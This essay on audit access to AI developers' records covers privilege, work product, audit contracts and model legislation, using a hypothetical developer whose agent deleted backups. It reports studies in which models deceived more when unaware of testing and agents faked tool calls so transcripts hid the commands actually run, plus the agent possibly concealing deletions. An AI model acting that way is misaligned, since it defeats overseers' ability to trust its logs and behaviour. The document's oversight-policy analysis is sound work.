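Attorney-client privilege is the easiest protection to lose. In *United States v. MIT* (1997), the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given its law firms' bills and the minutes of board meetings to the agency that audits American defence contracts, and the tax authorities later wanted the same papers. MIT argued that its government contracts had required the disclosure, but the federal appeals court for New England held that MIT had waived the privilege anyway, because it had chosen to take on those contracts.

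Showing work product to an auditor often does not waive its protection. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), Dow Chemical had shown its auditor, Deloitte, its analysis of a possible tax dispute for an audit of its accounts. The government subpoenaed Deloitte for the papers. The federal appeals court in Washington held that Dow had not waived work product protection, because Deloitte was not a potential opponent in the dispute and had a professional duty to keep Dow's information confidential. MIT lost its privilege, and it also lost its work product claim because the defence auditors might have disputed its charges.

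An AI safety auditor is harder to classify. It is unlikely to sue Larkfield, but if its contract lets it publish its findings or report to regulators, the broker can argue that Larkfield should have expected the material to reach an opponent. That freedom makes the auditor credible, but it also weakens the argument from *Deloitte*. Larkfield can avoid the problem by keeping its lawyers' papers out of the audit.

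Trade secrets keep their legal protection if the auditor agrees to keep them confidential, since sharing a secret under such an agreement is consistent with taking reasonable steps to protect it. Showing a secret to someone with no duty of confidence can end that protection.

A waiver of privilege may be narrow. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a defendant's lawyer had published a book describing some of his conversations with the defendant. The federal appeals court for New York held that this waived the privilege only for what the book revealed, because the defendant had not used the disclosed conversations in court.

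Larkfield therefore risks little by showing an auditor the trace (record 1) and the monitoring alerts (record 3). Neither was privileged, and a confidentiality agreement protects any trade secrets in them. The same is true of most of the red-team report (record 6). Larkfield should withhold its law firm's advice and the lawyer's AI analysis (record 5). An auditor can investigate the agent without them.

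### Showing privileged papers to an agency

A developer may also want to give a privileged document to an agency without losing the privilege against everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. The federal appeals court in St. Louis accepted the idea in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978), where a company had given the Securities and Exchange Commission a law firm's report on suspected bribery. The court worried that companies would stop commissioning such investigations if cooperating with the agency exposed the reports to private plaintiffs.

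Nearly every other federal appeals court to consider selective waiver has rejected it. In *In re Qwest* (2006), a telecommunications company had given investigators about 220,000 pages of protected documents under confidentiality agreements. The appeals court in Denver still let private plaintiffs obtain them. It doubted that companies needed selective waiver to cooperate, since Qwest had cooperated without any assurance that the courts would recognise it. The New York appeals court was more open to selective waiver for work product in *In re Steinhardt Partners* (1993). It declined to adopt a fixed rule and suggested that a confidentiality agreement with the agency might matter.

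Federal Rule of Evidence 502, adopted in 2008, limits how far a waiver extends but does not settle this dispute, because its drafters considered a selective waiver provision and dropped it. A company that deliberately gives a federal agency a privileged document must produce other privileged documents only if they concern the same subject and fairness requires considering them together. Rule 502(d) also lets a federal judge order that a disclosure "connected with the litigation" does not waive privilege, and that order binds other federal and state courts. A private agreement binds only the parties who sign it, unless a judge makes it part of an order.

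If Larkfield and the broker jointly asked an expert to examine the agent, the judge could protect Larkfield's disclosures to that expert under Rule 502(d). An audit meant to reassure other customers probably isn't connected with the lawsuit, so Larkfield could not rely on such an order. Its contract with the auditor would not bind the broker either, so protecting disclosures made in that audit would take legislation.

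### The auditor's own papers

An auditor's notes have little legal protection of their own. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the tax authorities demanded papers in which the accounting firm Arthur Young had estimated how much more tax its client, the oil company Amerada Hess, might owe. A lower court had created a protection for such papers, modelled on work product, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. It reasoned that, unlike a lawyer, who is the client's loyal adviser, an accountant who certifies a public company's accounts has a "public watchdog" function and owes allegiance to investors too.

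A safety auditor who reports to the public is more like Arthur Young than a lawyer. The broker could therefore subpoena the auditor's notes and test results, subject to the usual limits on relevance and trade secrets. Under *Deloitte*, however, any part of an auditor's memo that records what the client's lawyers think about a lawsuit can still be the client's work product.

Larkfield might try to avoid this by having its law firm hire the auditor. But the privilege claim could fail, as similar claims did in the data breach cases, and customers would have less reason to trust an auditor who works for Larkfield's defence team.

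### What access to ask for

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each word |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model indirectly, without being able to copy it |
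| White-box | Inspect, alter and copy the whole model |
| Outside-the-box | Read documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results |

A reasoning trace doesn't fit easily into this scheme, because it is an output that customers usually can't read. An audit contract should name the raw trace, because a developer could plausibly claim that "black-box access" means only the summary. Larkfield's alerts and red-team report are outside-the-box material.

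The trace matters because it can show whether a model suspects it is being tested, and models sometimes behave better when they do. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo, which tests models for deception, ran with OpenAI on the o3 model. The researchers edited o3's traces and measured how often it took covert actions, such as secretly withholding or distorting information. Removing reasoning about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

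An auditor who saw only o3's answers could have greatly underestimated how often it would deceive people in real use. Reading its reasoning traces would have revealed its suspicion that it was being tested, but measuring the effect of that suspicion required editing them. The contract should therefore specify whether the auditor may edit a trace and have the model continue from the edited text.

Traces also miss much of a model's awareness that it may be in a test. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos Preview model wrote that it might be in a test at a rate of 0.8%, while tools that interpret the model's activations found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%. Using a newer method that translates activations into ordinary language, Anthropic found signs of unmentioned awareness 16% of the time. The last two figures are estimates, because the tools can misread activations, but an outside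 auditor with only traces could not have produced them.

Apollo therefore asks for raw traces, activations, permission to fine-tune the model (train it further), and versions with fewer safety restrictions. Some developers can also suppress a model's internal signs of test awareness during their own tests, and Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same tool. Its general principle is that outsiders should get whatever the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can offer something equally good or show that outsiders don't need it.

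Apollo conducts such evaluations and would benefit from this rule, but the principle is sensible. A developer that has already built a tool for its own staff can't easily say that outside access is technically impossible. But outsiders must know what the staff used before they can ask for it, and a developer that runs only shallow tests internally would owe outsiders no more than that. The contract should therefore require the developer to list its internal methods, and should set a minimum level of access that doesn't depend on them.

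### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a useful starting point for that minimum. Developers may sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. Under Appendix 3.4, adequate access for a developer's own evaluators includes the chain of thought and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and logits. Gradients show how small changes inside the model would affect its output, and logits are the raw scores behind its choice of words.

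Appendix 3.5 also calls for independent outside evaluations, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that search properly but cannot find a qualified evaluator. The appendix is much less specific about what outsiders may see. Apollo wants official guidelines to fill this gap, which would make equal access a practical standard for signatories.

The code's terms on monitoring a model after release are also worth copying into a contract. Signatories promise not to train on outside evaluators' tests without permission, and not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. A signatory's disclosure policy can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

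These provisions probably do not cover Larkfield's agent, and the broker could not enforce them anyway. They still help an auditor negotiate, because a developer that calls a term unworkable would have to explain why large AI companies have accepted it.

### When more tests can replace deeper access

Developers resist deep access because it exposes their secrets, so it matters whether an auditor could use something else instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested this on three tasks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, as stand-ins for the auditor, and varied how much of the target model each probe could access, how many queries it had and the probe's size.

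In the first task, the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Extra queries and a larger probe helped most, and access to the model's internals added little. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

The second task was to catch a developer that cheats by returning the model's answer to a different question from the one the auditor asked. A probe given only the model's final yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. It did much better when it was also given the model's raw scores and internal layers. Goyal and colleagues used very small models, so the exact figures may not apply to a language model, but this kind of cheating would probably still be hard to detect from final answers alone.

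The third task was to detect lies by four language models with up to 72 billion parameters. The score here is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect:

| What the probe had | Score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one internal layer | 0.98 |

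Access to one internal layer improved the probes' scores more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts did, but each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. An auditor who can't get full white-box access might therefore settle for activations from a single layer. The probes were much worse at detecting kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more access made them worse at detecting one kind of lie.

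These results suggest that the auditor needs many test runs, and hardly any access to internals, to learn how often Larkfield's agent deletes backups. To learn whether the agent meant to hide the deletion, the auditor should ask for reasoning traces and activations, but shouldn't trust a lie detector that hasn't been tried on this kind of concealment. The study did not measure the value of reasoning traces, so Larkfield can't use it to justify offering extra test runs in place of the trace.

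### Terms that developers have accepted

The most detailed published terms come from the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They read about 1,300 agent transcripts with raw traces, mostly with the help of AI agents because the files were so long. OpenAI and the researchers had agreed on seven questions. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs.

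The researchers found from the traces and transcripts that some agents had learned to fake their tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while another ran. An ordinary log review might have missed this. There was clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The cases they saw were small tests, but the researchers could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor checking an agent's log therefore also needs records from the systems it connected to, which the agent could not have edited.

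The researchers could request more such data but had no direct access to it on OpenAI's infrastructure. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too. Goyal and colleagues cite these limits as evidence that auditors lack authority even after serious incidents. METR considers the exercise an excellent precedent and credits OpenAI with inviting the team back twice to fill gaps in the data. Both views are reasonable, because few developers have shown outsiders this many raw traces, but the researchers got them only because OpenAI agreed.

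Control over publication varies more than access does. METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, after Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read the models' chains of thought. METR says these companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports how Anthropic and OpenAI describe their usual practice.

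| Arrangement | What the developer controls | What the evaluator controls |
|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Release of non-public evidence | Text and conclusions |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Redaction of any non-public information, and a limit of 30 raw trace quotations | Conclusions, and a statement on whether important redactions went unexplained |
| OpenAI's usual practice | Removal of secret details | Whether to say that large cuts were made |
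| Anthropic, evaluators it has worked with before | No approval right mentioned | Methods, findings and what to publish |
| Anthropic, new evaluators | Review and sign-off of the report | Nothing final without sign-off |

Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two unnamed people, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". Another source told Reuters that information developers consider secret can also be needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

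OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help validate safety claims and protect against blind spots. A report the developer can veto does neither reliably. The first arrangement in the table is the best model, because a company can protect a secret by withholding a piece of evidence without changing the conclusion.

In its work on o3, Apollo had unusual access because it could edit reasoning traces as well as read them. Britain's AISI also tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. In 2025 OpenAI described giving AISI's testers the reasoning of a safety monitor so that they could find gaps more quickly. A developer that wants to protect secrets it gives to AISI should mark them as confidential, because AISI is a government body and Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers it. The Act has exemptions for information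 given in confidence and for commercial interests.

### Inspecting records without leaks in either direction

The offline computer that courts use for source code also suits an audit, if the auditor can search and annotate traces there and take away notes that both sides have checked for secrets. De facto white-box access serves a similar purpose for the model itself. The auditor sends its analysis program to the developer's servers and gets the results back, but never receives the weights. Apollo expects that sensitive tests could also take place in protected, isolated environments.

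According to Reuters, the developers' other proposals under discussion include having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. An employee watching an auditor can learn what the auditor suspects. The ban would reduce leaks to rivals, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

Auditors also have secrets to protect, including their tests. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer that knows about black-box tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Unlike the European Commission, a private auditor can't order the developer to stop logging its tests, but the contract could require a third party to hold the log until the auditor has finished or there are signs of theft.

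Technology can sometimes allow an audit without either side revealing its secrets. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer chip that runs an agreed program on encrypted data. The developer supplies the model, the auditor supplies the questions, and only the agreed result comes out. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy technology, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on a small model. A developer can also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model. This would detect the swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues' second task, but it still requires far too much computation for routine use on the largest models.

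Both methods suit a fixed test with a numerical result, but they are of little use for investigating an incident, because the auditor doesn't know in advance which line of the trace will matter. An offline computer is cheaper and better for Larkfield's trace.

### Clauses for Larkfield's audit

Larkfield may need other companies' consent before it signs. If it rents the model, only the supplier may be able to decrypt the trace, so the supplier should also sign the contract. Larkfield may also have promised to keep the broker's shipping records confidential, including any that the trace quotes. With those consents, the contract could include these terms:

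> 1. **Trace (record 1).** Larkfield will give the auditor the complete, readable trace of the job, including the agent's instructions and tool results. It will also provide database and server records that the agent could not edit, and the traces of 200 other jobs that the auditor picks at random.
> 2. **Alerts (record 3).** The auditor may read every alert, and the monitor's rules and thresholds, on an offline computer at Larkfield's office. It may publish when alerts went off and when staff opened them, but not the rules or thresholds.
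> 3. **Red-team report (record 6).** Larkfield will provide the testers' findings, prompts and raw results. It will first remove its law firm's advice and list each removal. Neither side intends to waive any privilege.
> 4. **New tests.** The auditor may run the same version of the agent, and edit its traces where technically possible. Larkfield will not read the auditor's tests before the report is final, and will never train on them.
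> 5. **Publication.** The auditor alone decides its conclusions. Larkfield has 15 business days to mark trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker for removal. The auditor may describe each removal and say whether it affects a conclusion. An independent expert will settle disputes within 10 business days.
> 6. **Legal demands.** The auditor will tell Larkfield promptly about any subpoena, unless the law forbids it. Nothing in this contract prevents the auditor from obeying a court or reporting a suspected violation of law to the authorities.
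> 7. **Independence.** Larkfield will pay a fixed fee in advance. The auditor will publish any job, consulting work, investment or job discussion that linked its staff to Larkfield or a competitor in the past four years.

If Larkfield hands over a privileged page by mistake, a judge may rule that it waived privilege despite the third clause, so removing privileged pages beforehand matters more than the sentence about waiver. Because of the sixth clause, the auditor cannot promise other customers or its own sources that its notes will stay secret.

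### Signs of a compromised audit

A reader of the finished report should find out who chose the evidence. OpenAI searched for signs of the intrusion to select the roughly 285 transcripts that METR's team first received, and the team said in its draft that this selection was incomplete. OpenAI then supplied a much broader set, which led the team to revise its report substantially. An auditor's conclusions deserve less trust if it received a selection from the developer and never asked for more.

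The hope of another invitation, like payment, gives an auditor a reason to be gentle, even if nobody asks it to be. METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. In a footnote, METR says it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions.

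The auditor's record of criticism helps show whether it has given in to that pressure. After reviewing non-public material behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) published its view that the evidence in the section on automated research did not adequately support the section's conclusion, and listed specific faults, including a staff survey it considered weak evidence. METR also reports that two researchers spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

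Personal ties are harder to see. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has published an independence standard, AEF-1. One item on its checklist asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that this misses people who have just left the developer or are waiting for a job offer from it. He cites METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, where one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic but the checklist answer was still "No". By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks its authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

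Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's investment but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, is assessing OpenAI after taking investment from Anthropic in 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and a disclosed minority stake needn't disqualify an assessor. But a competitor may gain from a harsh report, as the developer does from a favorable one, so readers should check for an assessor's ties to both.

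The wording of the auditor's report can also reveal a problem. A careful auditor says which version of the model it tested, whether it read raw traces or summaries, what the developer refused to provide and which conclusions the redactions affect. If Larkfield's auditor reports "no evidence of concealment" after reading only the reasoning summary, it has not examined the raw traces, where such evidence is most likely to be.

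## Writing a law that protects audit access

Larkfield's contract with its auditor cannot stop the broker from demanding the auditor's notes, and a confidentiality agreement with an agency usually cannot preserve a privilege against other people. Legislation could do both. Its drafters must decide who may inspect a developer's records, what they may see, who else can later obtain the results, and what the developer gains in return. The last two decisions conflict, because the more protection a developer gets for opening its files, the less an injured customer may be able to learn from them.

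### Four existing models

American law already protects candid records in several industries, by different means:

| Model | Who receives the information | What the law protects | What an injured person can still seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examination, 12 U.S.C. 1828(x) | Bank regulators | Any privilege the bank already had | Documents that were never privileged |
| Patient Safety Act of 2005 | Organisations that analyse errors for hospitals | Reports and analyses made for that purpose | Medical charts and other original records |
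| Aviation Safety Reporting System | NASA, the US space agency | The reporter's identity, and the reporter from most penalties | Flight records and anonymised reports |
| State environmental-audit laws | Sometimes nobody outside the company | The company's own audit report | Data that other laws require the company to collect |

Since 2006, a statute has let banks give privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else. Most courts refuse to recognise this kind of selective waiver without a statute. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that banks would otherwise have to choose between obeying their regulators and keeping their privilege. The statute leaves open whether a regulator can compel a bank to hand over privileged documents. JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It* advises that regulators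 can fully question in-house lawyers and examine their records, but NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes that power. An AI law should settle this question explicitly.

There is little direct evidence that the bank statute made banks more candid, but better evidence that confidential supervision can leave the public unaware of serious problems. Wells Fargo's staff opened accounts that customers had not asked for. One of the bank's regulators later admitted that its examiners had known by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about sales incentives and had not followed them up properly. The public learned of the problem from the *Los Angeles Times* in 2013. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors that depositors could not see. The general secrecy of bank supervision was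 more responsible for this than section 1828(x), but an AI law that copied both would carry the same risk.

**Hospitals.** Congress passed the Patient Safety Act to encourage hospitals to report and analyse medical errors. The U.S. Code's *Privilege and confidentiality protections* shield this material from subpoenas, discovery and freedom-of-information requests, and USLAW's *Self-Critical Analysis Without Fear of Reprisal* notes that they override any state law that would require disclosure. A criminal court can still obtain the material if it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere. The Act does not cover original records, so a patient can get the chart that shows a tenfold overdose, but not the hospital's analysis of how a nurse misread the label.

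In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that 59% of general hospitals in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, worked with one of these organisations, and that 80% of those hospitals thought its feedback had helped prevent harm. The effect on patients is much harder to see. The inspector general found that 27% of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in October 2008 and 25% in October 2018. An earlier study found that hospital staff failed to report 86% of harmful events even to their own hospitals' systems, so fear of lawsuits was probably not the only reason they didn't report harm.

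The Act has also led to disputes over what a hospital may put in the protected system. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), a Florida hospital withheld reports of harmful incidents from a patient's family because it had stored them there. Florida's supreme court ordered disclosure, holding that reports required by state law did not qualify for protection.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting confidential safety reports in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the next year. It removes names before sharing reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents. NASA has received more than two million reports.

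Airlines run similar programmes with the FAA. An industry and government safety team that uses such data credits its work with an 83% fall in the risk of death on American commercial flights between 1998 and 2008. Better cockpit warning equipment also contributed, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from confidential reporting. The FAA's separate programme for airlines that report their own violations failed seriously in 2007, when Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft and an FAA manager let it keep flying them. The case became public because two FAA inspectors went to Congress.

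Courts have disagreed about whether crash victims can obtain the reports that airline employees make. In 1997, a federal court in Florida protected some of these reports from disclosure. In 2008, a federal court in Kentucky ordered the airline Comair to produce such reports in litigation over a crash that killed 49 people.

In the early 1990s, the brewer Coors studied its own air pollution and told Colorado that the pollution was far worse than the state had thought. Colorado responded by fining Coors about $1 million. Businesses used the case to argue for audit privileges, and about half the states passed laws that protect a company's environmental audits, reduce penalties for violations it reports, or both.

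These laws have the weakest record of the four. A 1998 survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that they had no significant effect on whether facilities audited themselves. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2011) studied factories in Michigan, which had such a law, and found that audits did not significantly improve long-term compliance. The EPA opposed the privileges, and since 1995 it has instead reduced penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. Companies have disclosed violations at thousands of facilities without any federal privilege. Nobody knows how much wrongdoing the state privileges have hidden, because the audits that would reveal it are secret.

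The case for protection seems strongest where an individual reports to a neutral body that cannot punish them, and it is much weaker where a company keeps its own findings to itself.

### Who would inspect AI developers

Outside inspection of AI developers in the United States is still largely voluntary. In September 2026 six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The government also has testing agreements with several developers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that a further voluntary framework should give the government access to some models up to 30 days before release, under confidentiality and intellectual property rules that the White House does not plan to publish.

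Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would give embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, the same access as employees. Nine weeks later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall well short of the pledge. If he is right, the shortfall is a good argument for a statute, since a developer can narrow its own promise.

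Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that Congress require both outside auditing and embedded evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, gives more detailed terms in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, under which at least one qualified independent evaluator would publish a review of each frontier developer's tests and risk reports. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the evaluator could have no financial ties to the developer, and a rating and assignment system would stop companies from seeking out a lenient one. The plan also includes civil penalties for false statements.

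Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, also favour compulsory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, would give government a larger role. They compared nine American auditing regimes and found that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing themselves when the potential harm is large, the risks are uncertain, claims are expensive to check and the information is sensitive. They therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that need access to a model's internals, and that supervised private firms do most governance and security audits. Their study describes who does the auditing but doesn't establish which arrangement works best. They also estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff, which few AI agencies have.

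A sensible compromise would let an agency appoint private auditors, pay them from a fee on developers, and keep the right to inspect the most sensitive records itself. Developers would then have no control over which auditors are hired next.

### What inspectors and the public would see

The law should cover unreleased models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. If Larkfield claimed that its monitor stops any agent that tries to delete a backup, an evaluator could search the traces and logs for an attempt that the monitor failed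 to stop.

AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes frontier AI auditing, proposes four assurance levels to describe how thorough an audit is. Its founder Miles Brundage and colleagues define them in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would withstand the developer's attempts to deceive the auditor. A legislature could require a higher level for more dangerous models, which would also prevent a developer from advertising a brief review as a full audit.

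Other proposals would help researchers whom no agency has appointed. Spina Alì and Yu (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence between Transparency and Secrecy*, criticised the draft EU AI Act for reserving confidential safety documents for public authorities. They proposed access on request, modelled on the European Medicines Agency's rules for clinical trial reports. Anyone could register to read documents on a screen, and people who proved their identity could download them. Companies could ask the agency to redact commercially sensitive passages, and publication might be delayed by, say, a year. The agency could also require users to promise confidentiality and pay a deposit.

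This would suit test reports better than reasoning traces. A company can redact a clinical trial report in advance because it follows a set format, but private details could turn up anywhere in thousands of traces. It would be safer to give researchers a redacted sample of the traces under the stricter tier.

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A statute could make that promise binding. Farley and Lansang quote an outside auditor who said the law was probably the "biggest barrier" to such work. A safe harbour would let researchers test Larkfield's agent without fear of a lawsuit, but it would not give them the trace.

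### Bills that address privilege or traces

None of the best-known American measures solves the privilege problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not create an audit privilege or mention reasoning traces. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a model's code, training data and weights. The bill does not list traces either, although "detailed information" about the system might include them.

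The next Congress may take up the subject. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes two possible starting points: a federal blueprint that OpenAI published in June, and the draft Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January but may face White House resistance.

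### Candour against the injured person's evidence

A legislature could reward audited developers with protection from lawsuits. Early versions of California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have given developers with a safety certificate a defence against some injury claims. Amodei opposes that kind of protection, writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). That seems right, because an audit can miss a fault that later injures someone, and a developer protected from lawsuits has less reason to fix what the auditor missed.

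A privilege for audit records is a smaller reward and is easier to justify. Engineers who expect an opponent's lawyer to read their answers may tell an auditor as little as possible, which makes the auditor less likely to find a fault before it hurts someone. Companies may also leave recommended repairs out of their reports, as the data breach cases led lawyers to advise.

Such a privilege would make it harder for people who have already been harmed to prove their claims. The broker needs to show what Larkfield knew about the agent's habits before it sold the product, and a frank interview with an auditor may be the clearest evidence of that. Courts that refused to create a general privilege for self-criticism also doubted that companies would stop examining themselves without one.

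Fear of disclosure is a weaker reason to protect traces, though it might lead developers to train later models to write blander traces. Congress left hospital charts open despite a similar risk that doctors would keep vaguer ones. An AI law could reduce the risk by requiring developers to tell the auditor about any training that rewards or penalises what a trace contains.

Losing the auditor's analysis is a bigger problem for people with small claims. The broker can hire an expert to read the trace, but a self-employed driver whom the agent rejected probably cannot. The law on accident investigations offers a partial answer. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about American air crashes, but nobody may use them as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Victims can still use the investigators' factual reports, and they know from the conclusions where to look.

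### A model clause

Congress could combine these ideas in a clause like this:

> (1) **Access.** An auditor appointed by the agency may inspect any record relevant to a safety claim or an incident, including reasoning traces, agent logs and tests of unreleased models. The developer must keep these records for two years after the audit, or longer if a lawsuit requires it. (2) **Protected material.** In a civil lawsuit, nobody may obtain the auditor's notes, drafts or interviews, or use the auditor's conclusions as proof of fault. (3) **Unprotected material.** This clause does not protect facts, traces, logs, alerts, raw test results, or any other record that existed before the audit or that the developer would have made without it. The developer must prove that a disputed record qualifies for protection. (4) **Privilege.** The developer may withhold privileged legal advice and lawyers' work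 product from the auditor if it lists them. If it shares them, it keeps its protection against everyone else. (5) **Exceptions.** After reading protected material in private, a judge may release the parts that contain evidence of a crime, fraud or deliberate concealment, or facts that a party can no longer get elsewhere. A developer that relies on the audit in court loses the protection for material on the same subject. (6) **Publication.** The auditor must publish its conclusions, the version it tested and a list of the kinds of records it read. It may report suspected crimes to the authorities, and false testimony to the judge. (7) **Liability.** Passing an audit is not a defence to a claim for harm.

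A federal statute would be much more useful than a state one, because it could bind every court in the country. A state could protect the auditor's notes in its own courts, but a developer could not be sure that another state's courts would respect the protection.

Applied to Larkfield, the clause would have these results:

| Record | What the broker could get | What the auditor could get |
|---|---|---|
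| 1. Raw trace | All of it, with a protective order for any trade secrets | All of it |
| 2. Reasoning summary | All of it | All of it |
| 3. Monitoring alerts | The alerts and when staff opened them, with detection rules restricted to experts | All of it, including the rules |
| 4. Engineer's chat | The same as today, because the chat existed before the audit | The chat, unless it is work product |
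| 5. Lawyer's AI analysis | Nothing, in most circumstances | Only what Larkfield volunteers |
| 6. Red-team report | The report without legal advice | The same, plus any advice Larkfield volunteers |

The broker would lose one source of evidence it can seek now, the auditor's notes. In exchange, it would get published conclusions, and the duty to preserve the trace would begin even if no one had threatened to sue.

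Suppose an engineer tells the auditor that the agent also deleted a backup in April. The broker could not obtain the interview, but it could ask the engineer under oath when the agent first deleted a backup, and the engineer would have to answer truthfully. If the engineer said that it had never happened before, the auditor might be the only one who knew this was false, so the sixth term lets the auditor tell the judge.

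### How the clause could go wrong

A developer could abuse the protection by moving ordinary safety work into the audit. Larkfield, for example, could cancel its next red-team exercise, ask the auditor to run the same tests, and claim that the findings are protected. The third term would keep the raw results and traces open, but the broker would lose access to the testers' explanation of them. The agency should therefore require developers to do their own tests before release and to write a plain factual report after every serious incident. Documents that the law requires would then fall outside the protection, as the hospital's reports did in *Charles*.

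A developer could also shape the published conclusions by volunteering a law firm's favourable opinion under the fourth term and withholding an unfavourable one. The broker would see neither. The auditor should give no weight to legal opinions the developer has selected, and should list any it received. The fifth term applies only in court, so a developer could still quote favourable conclusions in its advertising. The legislature could extend the exception to advertising, though developers might then be reluctant to mention even a fair audit.

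Claimants could abuse the exceptions too. A broker's lawyer might allege concealment in every case to get a judge to read the auditor's notes. Before reading them, the judge should require some evidence from outside the audit, such as a trace in which the agent wrote about hiding a deletion, together with an alert that staff opened and ignored. The trace alone would be weak evidence of concealment by anyone at Larkfield, because the agent may have acted without their knowledge.

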